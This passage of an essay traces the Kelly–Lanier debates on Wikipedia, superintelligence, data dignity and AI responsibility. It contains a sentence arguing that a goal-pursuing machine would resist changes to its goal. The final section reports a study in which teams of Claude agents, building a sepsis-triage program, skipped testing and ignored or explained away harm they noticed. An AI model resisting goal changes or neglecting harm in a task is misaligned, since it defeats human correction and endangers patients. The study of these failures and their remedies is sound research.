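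Lanier called the result a toss-up, which was generous to Wikipedia, and objected to the choice of subjects. He argued that topics such as the kinetic isotope effect suited Wikipedia because they cause little controversy and attract a small number of competent, highly motivated graduate students. He was right that a good record in chemistry is little evidence of accuracy in the biographies of living people. But *Nature*'s sample did include Bjørn Lomborg, a controversial writer on the environment, so it was not quite as uncontroversial as he suggested. By his explanation, Wikipedia's success in science also came from a few people who know their subject, which makes it poor evidence for the wisdom of an anonymous crowd.

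### Kelly's reply

Kelly answered on Edge in June that Wikipedia was all it claimed to be, a free encyclopedia that its readers create, and that people had begun to treat it as a model for everything else. He thought this was a heavy load for something only a few years old. It now stood for bottom-up power in general, or what he had called, "for the lack of a better term", the hive mind.

He then said that Wikipedia was not a pure hive mind, and neither were the other examples people gave, such as link aggregators and open-source projects. Looked at closely, Wikipedia had an elite at its centre and much more deliberate management than most people realised, and he believed this was why it had succeeded so quickly. Natural selection works without any design, but it takes eons, and its main tool is death, which he considered about as dumb as a tool can be. The design that Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's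 co-founder, and his associates had built in allowed Wikipedia to do in a few years what blind evolution could not.

Kelly thought the web was new because it let people build systems that relied so much on the hive, whereas earlier technology had relied almost entirely on control. He said designers could now try hundreds of mixtures of the two, such as "dumb writers, smart filters" or the reverse. He called the hive dumb several times, but thought it smart enough to produce raw material that designers could improve. He wrote that ignoring the hive would be "even stupider" than listening only to it.

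Kelly guessed that in 50 years a significant portion of Wikipedia's articles would have controlled edits, peer review, verification locks and authentication certificates, while fast-moving areas would stay open. He allowed that Wikipedia's method might not be good for much besides encyclopedias, because a crowd may be suited to writing something the length of an article but not a book. With far more design, however, he thought the method might produce good textbooks or news by 2056, and he suggested that the hive mind would write far more of both than anyone then believed.

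Kelly concluded that the hive mind will always take us further than seems possible, and he cited Wikipedia as proof, calling it "impossible in theory, and only possible in practice". But he thought the hive mind would never take us all the way to our goal. "We are too impatient", he wrote, so we add design and top-down control. Since the enterprise had barely begun, he added, "it's the hive mind all the way for now".

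Kelly conceded that a crowd alone is dumb, that it needs direction, and that Wikipedia would need more quality control. The locks and peer review he predicted resemble Lanier's third condition and low-pass filter. They also shared the complaint about time, since Lanier had written that Wikipedia might improve and that "We might still need something better sooner."

They still disagreed about when to add the controls. Lanier wanted them before wikis gained any more influence, because he feared that a crowd on autopilot could turn into a mob, as crowds had under Maoism and fascism. Kelly expected them to arrive gradually and did not mention that danger. He also did not answer the complaint about voice. Peer review can make an article more accurate without making it sound as if a particular person wrote it.

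Impatience is also too narrow a reason for control. It explains why people would speed up a crowd slowly approaching the right answer, but not why they would correct one settling on the wrong answer. The four students whose guesses average 800 will not reach 1,000 by waiting. Somebody has to notice how tightly the beans are packed, and Lanier wanted to protect that kind of individual contribution.

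Kelly's use of Wikipedia as proof is also questionable because, if its design explains why it succeeded so quickly, its success does not show how far a hive can go without design. He admitted that his example was "impure" but offered no way to tell how much of Wikipedia's success came from the crowd.

### Whether Wikipedia was a hive mind

Wales rejected the description altogether. Lanier had written that the wiki world holds a core belief that the process will gradually correct whatever is wrong. Wales replied that he did not believe this and knew of no prominent Wikipedian who did. He said that people write Wikipedia as "individuals exercising the judgment of their own minds". He agreed with Lanier's closing advice that we should always cherish individuals first.

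Shirky called the hive mind "just a catchphrase" used by people who do not understand how Wikipedia works. He said a small group designed and enforced its editorial policy, using talk pages, article locks, votes on what to include, and mailing lists. Editors examined anonymous changes more closely than changes by contributors they knew. After a false biography linked the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations, Wikipedia had introduced new controls that put more weight on individual responsibility. Viégas and Wattenberg added that a few steady editors usually look after each article, and that real crowds gather only briefly, around current events and front-page articles.

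These facts weaken both men's arguments. Wikipedia's editors plan articles, argue about them and write policies, whereas nobody plans what a hive mind produces, so Kelly could not treat their work as a simple case of a hive. Rushkoff (2006), in *Response to Jaron Lanier's Digital Maoism*, similarly called Kelly's metaphor "overburdened" because people in online groups earn status and influence and are not interchangeable drones. Lanier had contrasted Wikipedia with Linux, whose programmers work under their own names and for personal glory. Shirky answered that both projects had many casual contributors, a few dedicated maintainers, and people who wanted the respect of knowledgeable peers.

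Kelly could still say that nobody planned the encyclopedia as a whole, even if editors planned its articles. Viégas and Wattenberg gave him some support by describing Wikipedia's policies and bureaucracy as emergent, which suggests that some of the control he called top-down had grown from the bottom up.

Lanier could say that he was attacking a belief about Wikipedia, however people actually wrote it. The law professor Yochai Benkler doubted that anyone held such an extreme form of the belief. But Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, had met people who came close. When he criticised Wikipedia in 2004 for failing to respect expertise, a surprising number of people replied that its success showed experts were no longer needed. He thought they cared more about equality than about being right.

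Lanier protested that many critics seemed not to have read his essay. In a note that Boing Boing added to *Responses to Jaron Lanier's Crit of Online Collectivism* (2006), a post that Edge reproduced, he said he had exempted Wikipedia and was criticising the wish to create an "oracle effect" out of anonymity. He had written that Wikipedia in itself was not the problem, but had also counted it among the fetish sites of "foolish collectivism". His complaint fits the aggregators better. Viégas and Wattenberg, who defended Wikipedia, agreed that Digg, Reddit and popurls could seem "faceless to the point of being soulless", and Kelly's reply did not mention popurls.

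## What each man said later, and how the claims have fared

In 2008 Kelly told Edge that Wikipedia had changed his mind about human nature and knowledge. Every leaderless writing project he had joined had produced "forgettable trash", and he had expected vandalism and mistakes to ruin an encyclopedia that anyone could edit. Wikipedia's predecessor, Nupedia, edited its articles laboriously from the top down and never took off. When its founders let anyone write, Kelly expected the new project to do even worse.

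Kelly thought Wikipedia succeeded largely because a reader can undo damage to an article more easily than a vandal can cause it, so a good enough article survives. He was surprised by how little supervision this took, and he thought the site's bureaucracy so small as to be invisible. But editors can also use the undo button to remove corrections. Somebody had kept restoring the claim that Lanier was a film director, which survived because it looked like good text.

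Kelly, who called himself "a fairly steady individualist", also wrote that a new type of communism or socialism was loose in the world, and that Wikipedia had made it desirable as well as thinkable. Lanier had put Mao in his title two years earlier to warn of a similar resemblance, but Kelly mostly welcomed the one he saw.

Kelly changed the emphasis in *The Bottom is Not Enough* (2008), an essay on his blog, The Technium. The essay repeated much of his 2006 reply to Lanier, including the point that Wikipedia has an elite at its centre, and added a reason why pure bottom-up systems are slow. Natural selection works through death, which provides only one bit of information. A death doesn't show which of an animal's traits was at fault, so improvement takes millions of years. A human editor can judge a case directly. For example, Jimmy Wales banned persistent vandals on the advice of trusted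 editors, which Kelly thought had saved years of tinkering with automatic rules. Kelly compared expertise to vitamins, because a system needs only a trace and too much is toxic.

The argument fits Digg and Reddit, where a vote is also one bit, better than it fits Wikipedia. A Wikipedia editor who rewrites a bad sentence contributes much more information than a vote would, even if that editor isn't part of any elite.

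Kelly wrote that he had "always claimed that nuanced view". *Out of Control* partly supports this, since he listed the drawbacks of swarms there and recommended hybrids. He also recalled siding with editors in the 1990s, when his friend Howard Rheingold wanted *Wired*'s website to rely on amateurs. But he had ended *Out of Control* by saying that only a mob can steer, and in his answer to Edge he had described Wikipedia as running on a minimum of rules and elites. He held both views for years and stressed whichever suited the occasion. By 2011 he was writing that humanity "is migrating towards its hive mind", in a passage that Pollock (2011) quoted on Andrew Sullivan's blog.

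### Kelly's doubts about superhuman machines

Kelly expected a machine smarter than people to appear eventually, but he did not expect it to transform the world at once. In *Thinkism* (2008) he imagined one arriving on 12 February 2045, Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day. Thinkism is his name for the belief that intelligence alone, without experiments and time, can solve hard problems. He argued that nobody could work out how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the papers do not hold enough data. Someone has to run experiments, which can go no faster than the living cells being studied. Physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider. A simulation can run faster than the thing it imitates, but people must still test it against the real thing.

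Kelly mocked a scenario in which a machine solved protein folding for artificial proteins within hours. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It had learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Kelly was right that the data had to come from experiments, but he underestimated how much a machine could extract from existing data.

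Kelly and Lanier exchanged views on Edge for a third time in November 2014, after Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned that AI might threaten humanity. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) called artificial intelligence a "fake thing", by which he meant a religious story about a new creature, added to useful techniques such as face recognition. He asked readers to imagine cheap drones that kill people. He argued that the danger would lie in the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world, whether teenagers or an algorithm sent the drones, and that society would have to control the actuator.

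Kelly replied in *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI* (2014), and began by counting Lanier among those who had raised an alarm, though Lanier had called the alarm a distraction. They agreed on the main question, since neither expected machines to take over soon. Kelly argued that AI was improving steadily rather than exponentially, which left decades to correct it, and that engineers would reprogram any system whose decisions they disliked. He could not see what a machine would gain by locking them out. One answer is that a machine pursuing a goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal, because once changed, it would no longer pursue the original one.

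The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, answered both men. Its *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) compared Lanier's point about actuators to saying that humans rule the planet because of their bodies rather than their intelligence. This is a fair objection to Lanier's general claim, because a more capable planner can do more harm with the same drones, but it does not weaken his practical advice to control the drones.

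Kelly made his fullest case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. A squirrel remembers the locations of thousands of acorns, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, yet neither ranks above or below us overall. He also argued that no mind can excel at everything, because engineering always involves trade-offs between strengths. A mind running on silicon, he wrote, would think differently from one running on living tissue, and copying the tissue would cost more than having a baby. He doubted that intelligence could grow without limit, since no other physical quantity does, and he repeated his objection to thinkism. He suggested thinking of AIs as "artificial aliens", valuable because they think differently from us.

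Kelly's reasons differ from Lanier's. In 2000 Lanier doubted that anyone could write good enough software, while Kelly assumed that engineers would build many powerful minds but denied that any would surpass us across the board. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of the university's technology policy centre, found Kelly's arguments unconvincing and predicted that machine intelligence would almost certainly surpass ours eventually. Even if intelligence has many dimensions, people would have good reason to call a machine smarter if it did better than them at every mental task they cared about. Intelligence may also have a limit, but people could be far below it, just as the Sun is much hotter than a human body even if temperature has a maximum.

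Kelly's claim about trade-offs has fared worst. He wrote that a general-purpose mind could not outperform specialised ones, but the same language models now write software, translate and prove theorems. In *Slop Style* (2026) he praised AI-made music videos about scientific papers. By his count, making one takes at least five kinds of expertise, and he called it "a job for a superhuman". A small specialised program can still do a narrow job more cheaply, so a trade-off in cost may remain.

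In 2014 and 2017, Kelly said that only the inputs to AI were growing exponentially. In October 2026, in a post called *Most Improbable Agent of You*, he estimated that better methods halve the computing needed for a given capability every eight months. Including hardware gains, he estimated that the cost halves every six to seven months. If hardware alone halves the cost every 24 months, the combined rate is 1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6 of a halving per month, or one halving every six months. At that rate, the same capability would cost about a thousandth as much after five years. These figures measure how quickly an existing capability becomes cheaper, not how quickly the best machine becomes smarter, so Kelly did not strictly contradict himself. But they do weaken his assurance that slow progress would leave decades for corrections.

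### Lanier and the people inside the machine

Lanier's later work was more about authorship. In May 2006, shortly before "Digital Maoism", Kelly had written in *The New York Times Magazine* that scanning and linking would join the world's books into a single connected text. Lanier answered in *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), his first book. He thought Kelly's forecast might come true and dreaded it. He argued that if software gave readers fragments without showing who wrote them or what surrounded them, there would in effect be only one book. He compared a society with a single book to North Korea and to medieval religious empires.

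In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier added an economic argument based on machine translation. For three decades researchers had tried and failed to find a compact algorithm that could translate with the help of two dictionaries. In the 1990s researchers at IBM and elsewhere got machine translation to work by matching phrases against a huge collection of human translations. Because language changes daily, translation services needed fresh examples from millions of translators, who received nothing for them while their own pay fell. Lanier contrasted the translators with buggy-whip makers, whom cars had made unnecessary, because the translators had lost income even though the services still needed their work.

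He extended this to language models in *There Is No A.I.*, an essay for The New Yorker (2023). In a passage that Grunberg quoted in *Hidden*, Lanier described OpenAI's GPT-4 as something like a larger Wikipedia, "mashed together using statistics". He wanted developers to treat such a model as a collaboration among the people whose work went into it. He proposed estimating which contributions mattered most to a given result, an idea he calls data dignity. UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), a recording of his talk on the essay, presents this as a basis for explaining what models do and for a different long-term economy. A language model comes close to the single book he had feared, and he wanted to restore the authors' names by tracing their contributions.

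The difficulty is measuring each contribution. One could train the model with and without a given page and compare the results. But if a thousand pages state the same fact, removing any one of them changes nothing, so each page scores zero, even though the model could not have learned the fact without at least one of them. A fairer method averages each contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could join. Ten contributors can join in 3,628,800 different orders, and a language model has many millions of contributors. Researchers can approximate such scores, but payments would depend on the approximation they chose.

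Lanier repeated the argument at a lecture in April 2026. According to Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026), he described AI as "a collaboration of humans" and rejected the picture of a "super alien angel" that will save or kill us. This conflicts with Kelly's view of AIs as artificial aliens, though Lanier did not name Kelly there. Lanier, who works in the industry at Microsoft Research, said he was "kind of down with" the tool itself but objected to the culture and economics around it.

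Lanier made a stronger claim on the podcast *StarTalk* in June. *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (Boran, 2026) reports him saying that anyone who opens the black box finds only people, and that seeing this would make problems such as hallucination (a model's tendency to invent facts) easier to handle. Tracing an output to its human sources would help when a model repeats one person's mistake, but it would help less with an invented citation, which may join a real journal, a real surname and a plausible title in a combination nobody ever wrote.

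Kelly takes a different view of contributors' rights. In *Arguments in Favor of AI Fair Use* (2026), he argued that American society should treat training language models as fair use, which would let developers copy works without permission or payment. But he has come closer to Lanier on sameness. In another post from late 2026, *New Units of Knowledge*, he predicted that the giant AIs serving everyone would deliver "abundant sameness". As a remedy, he proposed that each person have a personal AI trained on their own life. Lanier would rather credit the people whose work the giant AIs already contain.

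### Software that learned to write software

In 2000 Lanier did not expect computers to become virtuoso engineers. By late 2026 AI models were writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

Lanier's forecast was therefore wrong. His more careful conclusion, that faster hardware would not be enough without new ideas, has held up, since new designs and training methods for neural networks provided those ideas. But he underrated hardware. Kelly noted in 2026 that the most reliable known way to make these models smarter is to make them bigger, which takes enormous amounts of computing. At Brown, Lanier called it surprising that statistics about word order could produce such results.

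Software is now less brittle in some ways. A language model can usually handle a misspelled question that an older program might have rejected. The code the model writes can still fail because of one wrong character, but the model can often run the code and use the error message to revise it.

Kelly claims the success of neural networks for his side. In *Still Out of Control* (2026), he wrote that *Out of Control* needs no corrections beyond some typos, and he called neural networks "a perfect example" of what it describes. But in the original book he had written that hope of reason assembling itself from linked neurons had vanished. He correctly predicted that engineers would grow intelligent machines instead of designing every part, but he wrongly expected more from evolution than from neural networks.

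The way a network learns also differs from his one-bit picture of evolution. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired one and calculates which way to adjust every connection. A large model has billions of connections, so one error yields billions of small corrections, while a death in Tom Ray's simulated world yielded a single bit of information. The designers also choose the program's goal, which makes training less bottom-up than Kelly suggests. A later stage of training does resemble selection, because the model attempts many problems and the program rewards the attempts that pass a test. This stage also weakens Lanier's claim that a model contains only people, because the model learns partly from its own attempts.

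None of this directly refutes Kelly's criticism of thinkism. His argument predicts the least delay in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or test a program in minutes without waiting for cells to grow. The harder question for him is whether machines can speed up their own development, since much AI research is programming. In 2026 Kelly thought people seemed close to building an AI that could increase its own intelligence, but that nobody had done it yet. Models already do a growing share of the research that produces their successors, although people still direct it.

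A system can prove a theorem whether or not it feels anything, so such proofs don't affect Lanier's claims about experience. He never based his belief in human consciousness on what computers could not do. Lanier says on his website that he did his best in *You Are Not a Gadget* to show with ideas that consciousness exists, but that his album of duets, *Proof of Consciousness*, makes the case better.

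### Who is responsible in a team of machines

Better software also doesn't settle who is responsible for what machines do, and that question is harder to answer in the future Kelly now predicts. In *Swarm Intelligence*, an October 2026 post, he described a world fifty years from now in which countless small AIs depend on one another like the species of a coral reef. When this network makes a mistake, he wrote, there probably won't be a single author, owner or operator to blame. He called this diffuse liability "both a blessing and a curse". He expected people to manage the swarm like gardeners, with fences, permissions and constant intervention, and to develop new kinds of insurance and ways to estimate what would have happened without a given component. Kelly wants these estimates for assigning blame, but they are close to the calculation Lanier needs for paying contributors.

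Lanier wrote in 2000 that machine autonomy is no different from people abdicating responsibility. An experiment with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, bears on a practical version of this worry. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used five of Anthropic's Claude models to compare single agents with teams that ran on the same model. In the two programming tasks, each team had eight coders and a manager that divided the work.

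One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The agents had two goals: to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even with no false alarms, the total would be 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

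Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times and found that more capable models were not reliably safer in teams. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the lone agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the other two. In a second task, where a limit on misinformation in news recommendations conflicted with a target for views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

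The researchers attributed much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams less often tested the finished program, and when they noticed harm they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Averaged over the models, a lone agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The explanation worked less well for the news task. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the five models under test, labelled the agents' behaviour from the transcripts. It had access to the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its labels.

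Neither telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety nor having agents review one another's work closed the sepsis gap. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the average score by 26 points over the ordinary team. Combining the lead with a written safety specification raised it by 32 points and was the most reliable remedy. In the news task, an Opus 4.6 team with both still scored about 8 points below a single Opus 4.6 agent.

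Srinivasan and colleagues do not discuss Kelly or Lanier, so applying their results to the 2006 dispute is an interpretation. The teams were not hives in Kelly's sense, because a manager assigned the work and, in the ordinary team, the coders could not message one another. The failures therefore arose under top-down control. The results count less against crowds than against any group where nobody is responsible for the outcome, whether or not it has a boss. They support Kelly's view that a little well-placed control can do a great deal, and Lanier's view that an individual should answer for the result. However, the safety lead was also a program, appointed by the people who set up the team.
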